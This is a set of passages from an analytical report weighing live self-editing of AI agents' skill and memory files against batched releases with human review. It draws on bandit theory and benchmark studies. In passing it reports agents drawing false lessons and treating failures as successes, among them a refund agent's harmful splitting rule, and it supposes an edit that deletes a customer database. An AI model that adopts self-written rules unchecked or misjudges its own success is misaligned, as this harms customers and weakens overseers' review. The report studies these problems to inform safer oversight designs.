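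Unlike SkillOpt-Sleep, a dream as Anthropic describes it includes no test on held-out tasks. Any checking is up to the developer, who may have to compare two large stores. Preferring the latest value usually makes sense for a customer's contact details, but with notes about refunds, it could favour Tuesday's splitting rule over an older note about supervisors.

Dreams don't replace live editing either. Agents write to their memory stores as they work, and a dream cleans up the stores afterward. Suppose the shop starts a dream on Thursday evening and attaches the result on Friday afternoon. The dream works from a copy of the store, so the new store would presumably lack anything the agent saved on Friday morning. The developer can attach both stores to keep the Friday notes, but that also brings back the clutter the dream removed.

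### Releases through pull requests

Software teams already use pull requests for stages five and six. A pull request is a proposed change to shared files that colleagues can read and comment on, and it takes effect when someone merges it. Two companies have described systems that send skill edits through pull requests. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither mentions a check by an outside researcher.

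Engineers at Warp, which makes a command-line program for software developers, had complained that their code-review agent left unhelpful comments. Segner (2026) describes the remedy in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, a post on the blog of Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. The review agent works from a base skill. A second agent runs on a schedule with an "improver" skill, compares the review agent's output with people's reactions to it, and opens a pull request with a small edit to the base skill.

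In Segner's example, an agent that labels incoming bug reports and suggestions left off the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start on a design. A Warp employee pointed out the missing label in a comment and explained why it belonged there. On its next run, the improver collected recent comments like this one and opened a pull request proposing that the agent apply the label whenever a report describes a real problem, even if nobody has settled the design. The pull request named the comments behind the change. After a person merged it, the labelling agent used the new text.

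Warp expects some of the feedback to be wrong and advises teams to limit whose comments count. It also recommends tracking measures such as the time to merge a change and the number of contributors. Segner describes how the system works but gives no before-and-after figures for these measures, so readers can't tell how much it helps.

Salesforce's version has more safeguards. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a skill that writes other skills. Employees review each new skill in a pull request, and kept making the same comments. A weekly process now collects those comments and turns the frequent ones into edits to the skill-writing skill. It runs only if there are at least 15 merged pull requests to learn from, so that one reviewer's taste doesn't become a rule, and it waits while an earlier proposal is still open. Each run may make at most five improvements and change at most 100 lines.

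The edited skill then goes through three tests. In the first, it must activate for ten requests and stay inactive for ten others, while competing with more than 80 other skills. A script then checks 21 rules about names, format and length, and finally a language model grades the writing. If any result is worse than before, the run stops. Otherwise, the process opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

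Salesforce's process made changes in only two of six cycles. The first cycle fixed three frequent complaints about the main instructions, and the sixth changed only supporting files. Sechdeva concludes that the system had run out of things to fix. That may be right, but three of the cycles stopped because there was too little new feedback, and a few quiet weeks or tired reviewers would also have reduced feedback. Sechdeva proposes measuring success by how often the same comment recurs, which is a sensible way to monitor a release, but the account doesn't include those counts for the six cycles.

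Before the seventh cycle, Salesforce changed its rules for the header of a skill file, but the skill-writing skill kept producing the old format. Reviewers objected in five pull requests. In that cycle, the weekly process scanned 34 pull requests, found ten patterns and applied five corrections, including one for the header. The system's only evidence of the drift was the reviewers' comments, though Sechdeva says that no one except the system noticed it. Salesforce wants new skills to eventually merge without a human reviewer. Unless something else takes the reviewers' place, that would also end the comments that the weekly process learns from.

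## How much does an agent lose by waiting for the next release?

While a proposed edit waits for tests, review and a release date, the agent keeps working from the old text. Statisticians study a general form of this situation, called the bandit problem, in which a learner has to do well on a series of tasks while still finding out which approach works best. They have found that, under the usual assumptions, a learner loses very little if it can change its approach only a few times. Deployed agents rarely meet those assumptions, and when they don't, they can lose far more by waiting.

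### The bandit problem and regret

Suppose the shop has two versions of its refund skill. Version A completes 80% of refunds at the first attempt and version B completes 70%, but nobody knows this yet. For each request, the agent picks a version and sees whether the refund goes through. It has to try both versions to find the better one, and each request it handles with B is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed at the first attempt.

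Regret measures this loss. It is the expected total reward from always using the best option, minus the expected total reward that the learner collects. If the agent uses version B for 300 requests, its regret is 300 × 0.1, or 30 refunds. Write $T$ for the number of tasks, $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best option, and $\mu_{a_t}$ for the average reward of the option that the learner uses on task $t$. Then

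$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}\right].$$

A learner that updates after every task can keep its regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ tasks, even in the worst case. Because results vary by chance, it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tasks to detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two options. The learner loses up to $\Delta$ on each of those tasks, or about $1/\Delta$ in total. This total grows as the difference shrinks, until the difference is too small to detect within $T$ tasks. The learner then loses at most $\Delta T$. The worst case is where the two amounts are equal, at $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and the regret there is about $\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 tasks, or 25 weeks of refunds at the shop, that is about 100.

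### Learning with only a few updates

The batched version of the problem splits the $T$ tasks into $M$ batches. The learner chooses a policy at the start of each batch and sees the results only when the batch ends. Since it has no results when the first batch starts, $M$ batches allow only $M-1$ updates based on data. *FilingLoop* runs its agents this way, and its editor waits until every task in the batch has a score, even if some finish early.

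Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) wrote *Batched bandit problems* with clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat a group of patients and use the results to design the next trial. They analysed explore-then-commit, a method in which the learner uses both options equally often in the first batch and then runs a statistical test. If one option is clearly better, the learner uses only that one from then on. Otherwise it continues with both. If there is still no clear winner when the last batch begins, the learner picks the option with the higher average, because it will have no later chance to use what it learns.

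With two batches, the main decision is the length of the first, $t$. If one option is much worse than the other, the learner can lose an amount proportional to $t$ before dropping it. If the options differ by only about $1/\sqrt{t}$, the first batch is too short to separate them, and the learner may then commit to the wrong one and lose about $T/\sqrt{t}$ over the remaining tasks. A longer first batch increases the first loss and reduces the second, and the two balance at $t = T^{2/3}$. For $T = 10{,}000$ tasks, that is a first batch of 464 tasks and a regret of about 464.

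The same balancing works for more batches, and the best achievable regret then grows roughly as

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

Perchet and colleagues proved this for two options. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options $K$, which multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{K}$. Both papers also prove that no other method can do much better. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its figures are useful for comparison but don't predict how many refunds would fail.

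| Batches | Updates from data | Growth of regret | For 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $T$ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| 3 | 2 | $T^{4/7}$ | 193 |
| 4 | 3 | $T^{8/15}$ | 136 |
| 10,000 | After every task | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 |

The first update brings most of the benefit. With three updates, the learner comes within about a third of what it could achieve with 9,999. In general, the number of batches it needs to come close to $\sqrt{T}$ grows only as $\log \log T$, so it hardly changes between a thousand tasks and a million. The best choice may depend on the case, as it would if one skill suited small refunds and another suited large ones. According to *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026), recent methods for such problems also need only about $\log \log T$ updates if the cases keep arriving from the same mix.

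These low figures depend on when the updates happen. With four batches, the schedule used by Gao and colleagues updates the agent after about 136, 1,585 and 5,412 requests. The first batch is short because the learner has no evidence yet, and later batches can be longer because it has more. If the shop instead split its 10,000 requests into four equal batches, the agent would handle 1,250 requests with the worse version before its first update, compared with 68 on their schedule.

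But companies usually release on a fixed calendar. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, studied learners that can't choose their update dates. In a fixed environment, regret stays near the level of updating after every task, apart from logarithmic factors, if no batch is much longer than all the earlier ones together. The shop's agent handles 400 requests in its first week without any evidence. It starts the second week with evidence from 400 requests, and the eleventh with evidence from 4,000. The agent therefore loses the most from a weekly calendar when a skill is new, and the shop could reduce the loss by updating the skill more often in its first few days.

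The table also describes the hardest case, in which the options are nearly equal. When one option is clearly worse, a learner that updates after every task finds out quickly, and its regret grows only as $\log T$. Batching can then multiply the regret by about $T^{1/M}$, which is a factor of ten for four batches and 10,000 tasks. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a number of batches proportional to $\log T$ is enough to remove this extra regret. This is more than $\log \log T$ but far fewer than one update per task.

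### When the environment changes

So far, each version's success rate on the skill has stayed constant across all 10,000 tasks, but the shop's refund service changed over a single weekend.

Esfandiari and colleagues analysed an example very close to this. Two options both pay nothing at first. At a random moment, one of them starts to pay 1 per task and continues to the end. The learner can't react until the batch is over, and on average half the batch is still to come. It doesn't know which option has improved, so it can expect to collect only half of the available reward. The expected loss is therefore at least a quarter of the length of the batch in which the change happens. With $B$ equal batches, this gives

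$$\text{regret} \;\geq\; \frac{T}{4B}.$$

For 10,000 tasks and four batches, the regret is at least 625, far above the 136 in the table. It is inversely proportional to the number of batches, so halving it takes twice as many releases. Unequal batches increase the regret, because the change is most likely to fall in a long one. The schedule that worked best in the fixed environment has a last batch of 4,588 tasks, and by the same formula its regret would be at least 945.

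With weekly releases, the 10,000 refund requests make 25 batches, and the lower limit on the loss is 100. The shop's actual loss would be larger because its agent keeps using the broken skill until Friday instead of guessing between two options. If the service changed at a random moment in the week, about 200 requests would start from the broken skill on average. The refund example has 390 because the service changed just after a release, which is nearly the worst time.

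A learner that updates after every task also does worse in a changing environment, because old results become less useful and can mislead it. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) finds that when the total change in rewards is capped, the best achievable regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 tasks, that is 464, compared with 100 at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for unchanging rewards. If the total change grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so does the regret, whatever method the learner uses.

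The proof in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides the regret from a changing environment into three parts: regret from continual testing, from the delay before the learner notices a change, and from learning again afterwards. The change to the region code added almost nothing to any of these, since the error message exposed it at once and the fix took four minutes. Almost all of the shop's loss came from a further delay, while the agent had the fix but was not yet allowed to use it.

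### Late results

A learner may also be free to change its policy at any time but receive the results late. The shop would be in this position if it learned only a week later, from complaints, which refunds had gone wrong. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) compared stochastic environments, where each option's rewards vary by chance around a fixed average, with adversarial ones, where rewards may follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner.

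In the stochastic environment, delay adds a fixed amount to the regret. A result from last week is as informative as one from today, so the agent loses only what it could have gained from results that haven't arrived yet. Suppose each result arrives 399 tasks late, about a week at the shop. With two options and rewards between 0 and 1, the delay adds at most 399 to the regret, however long the agent stays in use.

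In the adversarial environment, delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learning method side by side, and each copy waits for its own result before it acts again. A delay of 399 tasks requires 400 copies, so each handles only one task in 400. If regret without delay grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the delay makes it 20 times as large, or 2,000 instead of 100 for 10,000 tasks. This was an upper limit, and Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower limit for bandits. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) later improved the upper limit and proved a lower one that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The improved limit, as Esfandiari and colleagues quote it, reduces the factor for two options from 20 to about 14.

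Qiao and Wu reached a similar result for release calendars. In an adversarial environment, regret grows with the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. For 25 weekly batches of 400 requests, that square root is again 2,000. Because the lengths are squared, one long gap adds more regret than several short ones covering the same number of requests. If the shop skipped four releases over the holidays, five weeks would merge into one batch of 2,000 requests, and the figure would rise to about 2,700. A learner that doesn't know the release dates in advance can do about as well as one that does, so irregular dates aren't a problem in themselves.

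A real shop probably falls between the two environments. Its refund service stays the same for months and then changes without warning. An agent there loses little by waiting during those months, but much more by waiting in the week of the change.

### Where an agent differs from a bandit learner

A bandit learner chooses from a fixed list of options, and a good option stays on the list even if the learner neglects it for a while. The learner can also ignore an update it doesn't need, so more chances to update never make it worse off. An agent that edits its own skill instead creates a new option of unknown quality with each edit, often by overwriting the old one.

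Frequent updates can themselves do harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly condensed an agent's experience into general lessons. On simulated science tasks, the agent's score peaked near the 20th update and then fell through the 100th, in some cases below the score of an agent with no memory. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, an environment for testing agents that modify themselves, also report that frequent updates may fail to improve results on held-out tasks. The bandit results don't account for this harm, so they overstate the advantage of live editing to the extent that agents make their own text worse.

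The bandit learner also gets a true reward for the option it used, while an agent often gets no score or a misleading one. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) derives an upper limit on regret for changing environments where the learner can observe only some of its rewards. The limit falls with the cube root of the number of observations, so the shop would have to check eight times as many outcomes to halve it. But more observations wouldn't help with Tuesday's splitting rule, since each split refund counted as a success.

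A learner can do well with few updates only if it stores enough information about what happened between them. According to *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026), a learner with $K$ options and $W$ bits of memory needs at least on the order of $K/W$ batches to stay near the best regret. A release process that stores every trajectory has plenty of memory, but an agent that keeps only a one-sentence lesson and discards the incidents behind it may not have enough. However, the theorem is about bandit algorithms, and nobody has tested it on skill files.

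### A break-even rule for live editing

None of the bandit results includes review, which is a main reason for waiting. A rough calculation can weigh what review prevents against what the wait costs. It needs these quantities:

- $p$ and $q$ are the chances that an edit is helpful or harmful.
- $g$ is what a helpful edit gains per day, and $l$ is what a harmful one loses per day.
- $W$ is the waiting time in days.
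- $D$ is the detection time in days.
- $c$ is the share of harmful edits that review catches.

Under live editing, a helpful edit starts work $W$ days earlier than it would in a release. Averaged over all edits, the gain from this is $p \cdot g \cdot W$. A harmful edit stays in use for $D$ days. If review would have missed it, it does the same damage under either design, only later under a release, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If review would have caught it, live editing is responsible for the whole loss, which averages $c \cdot q \cdot l \cdot D$ per edit. Live editing comes out ahead when

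$$p \cdot g \cdot W \;>\; c \cdot q \cdot l \cdot D,$$

and the two designs are equal when

$$c \cdot D = \frac{p}{q} \cdot \frac{g}{l} \cdot W.$$

In the EvoGuard experiments of Wang and colleagues, 50% of single-task rewrites helped an agent on simulated household tasks and 42% harmed it, so this example uses $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.42$, with $W = 7$ days. If a harmful edit loses as much per day as a helpful one gains, live editing and batched releases do equally well at $c \cdot D = 8.3$ days. If it loses ten times as much, they do equally well at 0.83 days. The table converts these values into the longest detection time at which live editing still does at least as well.

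| Share of harmful edits that review catches | If $l = g$ | If $l = 10g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3 days | 0.83 days (20 hours) |
| 50% | 16.7 days | 1.7 days (40 hours) |
| 20% | 41.7 days | 4.2 days (100 hours) |

At the refund shop, the bookkeeper found the splitting rule after 52 hours. If that delay is typical and harmful edits cost no more per day than helpful ones bring in, the shop should edit live, even if its reviewers would catch every harmful edit. If harmful edits cost ten times what helpful ones bring in, waiting a week is worthwhile once review catches more than about 38% of them. Reviewers who haven't heard of the €500 rule might not catch that many.

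These numbers are only an illustration. The values of $p$ and $q$ come from a benchmark, and a refund agent may write better or worse edits. Seven days is also a long wait for a weekly release, since an edit proposed at a random moment waits 3.5 days on average, plus any time for checking. Setting $W = 3.5$ halves every figure in the table. The rule also assumes that harm builds up evenly from day to day. If an edit leads the agent to delete a customer database on its first use, quick detection doesn't help much.

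A supervisor could also release edits one at a time instead of on a fixed schedule. If the supervisor approves each edit after 25 minutes, the value in the first row of the table for $l = g$ falls from 8.3 days to about 30 minutes. Review would then be worth the wait unless people noticed harmful edits within half an hour, which seems unlikely for an edit like the splitting rule.

That result depends on the rule's assumption that review is free. Someone has to read the edits or pay for test runs, and Wang and colleagues note that testing a skill on held-out tasks costs far more than the single task that prompted the edit. Including review means adding the cost of reviewing one edit to the left side of the inequality, in the same units as the gains and losses. The extra term is small for an agent that proposes one edit a week. But an agent that rewrote its refund skill after every request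 would produce 80 edits a day, and an employee who spent five minutes on each would need six hours and forty minutes to read them.

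## Do edits made after a single task help, compared with edits learned from many?

An edit made after a single task is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. On some benchmarks, an agent that keeps every such edit still does better than one that never learns, but on others it gains nothing. Researchers have rarely compared these edits with edits learned from many tasks while keeping everything else equal. In the two closest comparisons, learning from many tasks did slightly better. However, an agent may adapt faster to a changed rule if it learns after each task.

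### What one rewrite does to a skill

The most detailed evidence on single-task edits comes from EvoGuard, where a trained model accepts or rejects each rewrite. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They gave each of six task families, such as heating an object or putting away two objects, its own skill document. Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, read the current skill and the trajectory and outcome of one task, then rewrote the whole document.

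To test whether a rewrite helped, the researchers ran the agent with each version of the skill on 100 other tasks from the same family. Of 1,137 rewrites, 50.0% scored higher than the skill they replaced, 42.2% scored lower and 7.7% tied. Training the same model to write skills made little difference, as 40.0% of its 900 rewrites still scored lower.

About 81% of the 1,137 rewrites changed the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a difference of a few points may be chance. About 11% raised the rate by at least 10 points, and about 8% lowered it by that much. The break-even calculation for the refund shop counted changes of any size, with 50% of rewrites helping and 42% harming. Counting only the large changes raises the ratio of helpful to harmful edits from 1.2 to 1.5, which moves the break-even point from 8.3 to 10.3 days and so favours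 live editing a little more.

### Keeping every rewrite still beat having no skill

Wang and colleagues then ran the whole loop as it would run in deployment. Each family began with an empty skill, and the agent worked through ALFWorld's two test sets one task at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. The first column also averages over both test sets and over agents using the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

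| What happens to each rewrite | 4B and 8B agents | 32B agent, first test set | 32B agent, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no skill | 36.7 | 51.7 | 58.2 |
| The agent keeps every rewrite | 45.5 | 53.6 | 61.2 |
| The agent uses a random version from the skill's history | 44.4 | 59.3 | 64.2 |
| An untrained model chooses between old and new | 45.5 | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| EvoGuard's trained selector chooses | 56.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 |

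Keeping every rewrite is live editing with no check. It scored 1.2 to 18.9 points higher than having no skill, with all three agents and on both test sets, even though nearly as many rewrites hurt as helped.

However, with the smaller agents, a random version from the skill's history did about as well as the newest one, and with the 32B agent it did better. If each edit had improved the skill, the newest version should have clearly outperformed the older ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a skill at all, and little from rewriting it repeatedly.

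Results on the other benchmarks were weaker. On WebShop, a simulated online store, keeping every rewrite raised success from 14.7% to 15.8% with the 4B agent and from 16.1% to 18.1% with the 8B agent. On ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments, success fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, although a score that credits partial progress rose slightly. On the 175 programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the pass rate fell from 26.1% to 25.7%, a difference of less than one problem. EvoGuard's selector scored highest on all three benchmarks. Its largest gain was on ScienceWorld, where success reached 15.3%.

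### How the selector decides

The selector is another copy of Qwen3-4B with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt describes the task family and contains the old and new skill texts, labelled A and B in random order. The prompt ends just before the letter of the better skill, and the selector keeps the skill whose letter the model gives the higher probability. This takes 24 milliseconds. The prompt doesn't include the task, the trajectory or the outcome that led to the rewrite, so the selector can compare the skills only by their wording.

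Wang and colleagues trained a model to pick the better of two skills, using 24,000 pairs whose measured success rates differed by at least 10 points. On new pairs, it picked the better skill 95.0% of the time. When one skill was a rewrite of the other, which is the choice it faces in deployment, it was right 86.3% of the time. Without the training, the same model was right on 48.2% of the new pairs, no better than chance, and mostly chose the option labeled A.

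The untrained model accepted about 70% of rewrites and, with the smaller agents, did no better than accepting every rewrite. Letting it reason at length before answering didn't help. The trained selector accepted only about 43%, and the skills it kept were shorter, averaging about 365 tokens compared with 560 when the agent kept every rewrite.

To train the selector, Wang and colleagues scored about 2,000 skills on 100 tasks each, which takes roughly 200,000 task attempts, and they trained a separate selector for each benchmark. The refund shop has no simulator in which it could issue 200,000 test refunds. Each EvoGuard edit comes from one task, but the selector learned which edits to accept from a very large number of tasks, so the result doesn't show that single tasks provide enough evidence. Wang and colleagues also didn't test edits written from batches of trajectories, so the 56.5% doesn't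 show whether live editing beats batched release.

In some task families, skills lowered the success rate even with the selector. On the first test set, the 8B agent completed 61.1% of the tasks with two objects when it had no skill, 41.7% when it kept every rewrite and 50.0% with EvoGuard. On the second test set, the 32B agent's success at heating objects fell from 50.7% with no skill to 15.9% when it kept every rewrite and 33.3% with EvoGuard. But the 4B agent improved at heating on the first test set, from 10.4% with no skill to 29.2% when it kept every rewrite and 54.2% with EvoGuard. These groups contain only 16 to 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. The selector compares only the current skill with the latest rewrite, so once a skill has replaced the empty document, the agent can't go back to having none, even in a family where it would do better without one.

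### Repairs that don't carry over to other tasks

Wang and colleagues tested each skill on tasks from the same family. It is harder for an edit to help with tasks unlike the one that prompted it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They used a version of SkillOpt that learns online, in a single pass through a stream of tasks, and keeps the held-out validation test. They ran the same experiment with ReasoningBank, which saves lessons as memory, and Evo-Harness, which merges lessons from failed tasks into skills.

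The researchers chose hard conditions. Each stream contained only tasks that the model had already failed three times, up to 200 of them on ALFWorld. The agent started with no skills or memory and learned only from its failures. Neither the agent nor the model that wrote the edits was told whether an attempt had succeeded. At intervals, the researchers froze what the agent had learned and tested it on a fixed set of other tasks.

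After an update, the agent could often solve some of the tasks it had just failed. Its success on other tasks barely rose, and sometimes it fell:

- On WebShop, where scores run from 0 to 100, online SkillOpt moved the model GLM-5.1 only from 27.4 to 27.7. Qwen3.5-27B was an exception and improved from 21.6 to 32.2.
- Also on WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8.
- On tasks in a discussion forum, Qwen3.5-4B with ReasoningBank fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, or from seven completed tasks to two out of 27.

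SkillOpt's scores fluctuated less than those of the other two methods, perhaps because its validation test rejected many edits. More experience didn't solve the problem, as results were similar over a stream of 800 ALFWorld tasks.

Many of the lessons were wrong. Three annotators compared the updates with the trajectories behind them. For SkillOpt with Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, 43.8% of the updates they reviewed presented something that had contributed to the failure as good practice, and 39.7% gave the wrong cause for the failure. An update could count in both groups. In another case, an agent with saved memories had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept searching until it ran out of steps. It then saved a memory that recommended searching all containers of one type in numerical order, because this had "successfully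 located the target statue". The refund agent similarly drew its splitting rule from a step that had seemed to work.

Correct lessons didn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues also tested agents with only the lessons that people had verified. In all five combinations of model, method and benchmark, these agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had originally failed. But in four of the five, they did no better on other tasks than agents without lessons, because even the correct lessons were tied to the steps of one task.

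Agents' scores on other tasks rose more when they learned only from successful attempts than when the researchers told them the outcome of each failure or let them investigate it further. The successful attempts came from easier tasks, which may explain part of the difference. By this standard, the region-code edit is promising because the agent saved a call that had worked, not just a theory about why the first call failed.

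Zhao and colleagues moved SkillOpt from offline to online use but didn't run the offline version on the same tasks. The online version's poor results may therefore be due to the difficult tasks, the hidden outcomes or the reliance on failures, rather than to learning online. Their version also still groups trajectories into batches and tests every candidate, so it works more like a series of small, frequent releases than like live editing.

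### How much depends on reliable feedback

Evo-Harness did much better when its own developers tested it. In *EVO-HARNESS*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the agent see test results and error messages. After each failed task, the agent proposes a lesson. After every 16 tasks, by default, a model compares the proposals with the existing skills and decides whether to add, merge, revise or skip each one. The agent can keep at most five general skills and five per topic, so the model has to combine them.

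With Claude Opus 4.6, Evo-Harness scored higher on all five benchmarks than the same agent without learning. The largest gain was on command-line tasks, from 62.9% to 73.0%. The other four gains were between 3.3 and 4.5 points.

The researchers ran several rival methods on the same streams. One was Agentic Context Engineering (2025), which builds a playbook of strategies through small updates. It scored between 1.3 points below and 0.2 points above an agent without learning. Developers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these results may understate how well it can work. Still, several rivals scored below the agent without learning on most benchmarks.

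Wei and colleagues also varied the feedback on two of the benchmarks, CL-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real software problems:

| What the agent learns about the outcome | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.5 | 63.7 |
| Only its own judgement | 28.0 | 61.7 |
| Pass or fail | 29.9 | 67.3 |
| Pass or fail, with error messages and other details | 34.0 | 67.0 |

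An agent that judged its own success did worse than one that learned nothing. Hermes may have the same problem, because it also relies on the model's own judgement of success. It receives error messages from its tools, but Tuesday's split refund produced none once the two halves had gone through.

The same skills may also help one model and hinder another. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 70.7% to 75.3% with skills it had written, and to 76.0% with skills written by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet fell from 58.0% to between 55% and 56% with either set of skills.

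### Skills written by people and by models

An even quicker way to get a skill is to have a model write one from general knowledge, before it has attempted any tasks. SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark, compared such skills with carefully prepared ones. *SkillCAT* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, the prepared skills generally helped, while the automatically generated ones gave inconsistent gains.

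Later results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 with each kind of skill on spreadsheet tasks and questions about tables. They also used each skill as the starting point for methods that learn from many tasks. The table shows average success rates, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Starting skill | Smaller model (35B), as written | Larger model (122B), as written | Larger model, after Trace2Skill | Larger model, after SkillOpt |
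|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 25 | – | – |
| Written by a person | 9 | 62 | 70 | 69 |
| Written by a model | 20 | 25 | 41 | 72 |

The human-written skill more than doubled the larger model's success but almost halved the smaller model's. A human-written skill had also lowered a small model's score in the SkillOpt tests. The model-written skill made almost no difference to the larger model. So a team can't assume that a skill will help just because an expert wrote it or because it worked with another model.

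The last two columns suggest what learning from many tasks adds. SkillOpt's edits took the model-written skill from nearly useless to slightly better than the human-written one. Trace2Skill, which has no validation test, brought the same skill only to 41%, while EvoSkill, another method with held-out validation, reached 72%. Learning from many tasks seems to help most when some of them are held out for validation, though the methods differ in other ways too. All of these methods learned offline, so the table doesn't show how live editing would have done from the same starting points.

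### What agents lose as they learn

An edit can help an agent with new tasks but make it worse at something it could do before. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, looked for this problem in simulated trading. Their agents went through five learning episodes. Before the first episode and after each one, the researchers froze a copy of the agent's skills or memories and tested it on episodes the agent never learned from.

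The table shows results for five methods that write skills. All figures are differences from an agent that didn't learn, in the benchmark's own score units. For the last column, the agent learned one type of task for two episodes, then other types for three. The column shows how much of its ability at the first type it lost, so lower figures are better.

| Method | New episodes of a familiar kind | Episodes under changed conditions | Loss of the first ability |
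|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.48 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 |

All five methods helped on familiar episodes, but three did worse than no learning under changed conditions. SkillBoost did best in both settings, though it is Lin and colleagues' own method. SkillOpt was the only one that increased forgetting. Its scores fell slightly less often than those of the agent without learning (20.8% of cases compared with 23.6%), but the drops were almost twice as large. An average over all tasks can hide such losses. SkillOpt also had only five episodes to learn from, while its developers designed it for hundreds of training tasks.

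An agent can forget earlier tasks even when it isn't editing itself. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) switched off learning and gave agents a growing collection of skills, tools or specialist helper agents. Success on earlier tasks fell by 13.8% as the number of skills grew, by 12.1% with more tools and by 46.4% with more helpers. Everything those tasks needed was still available, but the agent had to find it among many other options. Adding twenty skills in one release could presumably cause the same confusion as adding them live.

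For skills, the overall effect was modest. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5, completed 18.9% of a set of office tasks whether it had the full collection or only the skills each task needed. One likely reason is that agents running on GPT-5 hardly ever opened a skill. Skills won't confuse an agent that doesn't open them, but editing them won't help it either, even if the edits are well tested.

### The closest direct comparisons

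A fair test of the two designs would run one editing method on one stream of tasks, with the same model and the same budget, and vary only how many tasks pass before each edit. None of these studies does exactly that. Three of them contain something similar:

| Study | Learning as tasks arrive | Learning from many tasks together | Are the conditions equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, software problems | 75.0% | 73.4% | No, the agents learned from different tasks |
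| Lin and colleagues, trading memory | −0.17 | −0.09 | Yes, nearly |
| Ke and colleagues, learned skills | 22.1% | 23.6% | Same experience, but no edits after single tasks |

The comparison by Wei and colleagues seems to favour live editing. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of the problems without learning, 73.4% with skills from a separate set of training problems, and 75.0% when Evo-Harness updated the skills during the test. But the 1.6-point difference between the last two results is at most five problems. The agent that updated its skills could also learn from the results of earlier test problems, many from the same software projects as later ones. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the skills from the training problems, but the paper doesn't make clear which model wrote the skills updated during the test.

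Lin and colleagues came closest to a fair test, though with memories rather than skills. One agent saved a rule after every episode, while another used a rule only after several episodes had supported it. Both used the same model on the same streams and almost the same number of tokens (36.5 million and 35.4 million). Waiting for more evidence gave better results on familiar episodes (−0.04 compared with −0.46) and under changed conditions (0.06 compared with −0.17). Over all the tests, however, both agents did worse than one that learned nothing.

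In some streams, the researchers reversed the underlying rule after the third episode. Within two more episodes, the agent that learned from single episodes had gained 0.72 relative to the agent without learning, while the more cautious agent had lost 0.18. None of the gains in this part of the study was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, the pattern matches the bandit results, where waiting hurt performance most after a change.

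Ke and colleagues found that a method that learns skills with a teacher's feedback scored 1.5 points higher when it received all its experience at once than when it received the same experience in stages. The skill tests contained 216 tasks in total, so the difference is about three tasks at most. Each stage also covered many tasks, so the comparison is between larger and smaller batches.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues separated the effect of testing edits from the effect of their timing by comparing one skill-updating method with and without a test that each edit had to pass. With the test, the share of updates saved fell by 61 percentage points, while performance rose by 0.37 on familiar episodes and by 1.42 under changed conditions. But the test was unreliable for individual edits, matching the results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. It reduced the share of harmful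 edits that got through from 12.4% to 6.2%, mostly by letting fewer edits through, and raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

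## What does review before release catch, and what does it miss?

Review before release catches edits that conflict with the week's records, lower a test score or look wrong to someone who knows the rules. It often misses small effects, rare failures and harms that nobody thought to test for. Waiting for a batch gives the reviewer more evidence, but a test on a few dozen tasks is still a poor way to tell good edits from useless ones.

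### What a batch shows a reviewer

A reviewer of a single live edit sees one incident. By Friday, the shop's records contain hundreds of "region missing" errors, and every refund that eventually went through included a region code, so a reviewer can accept the edit without a statistical test.

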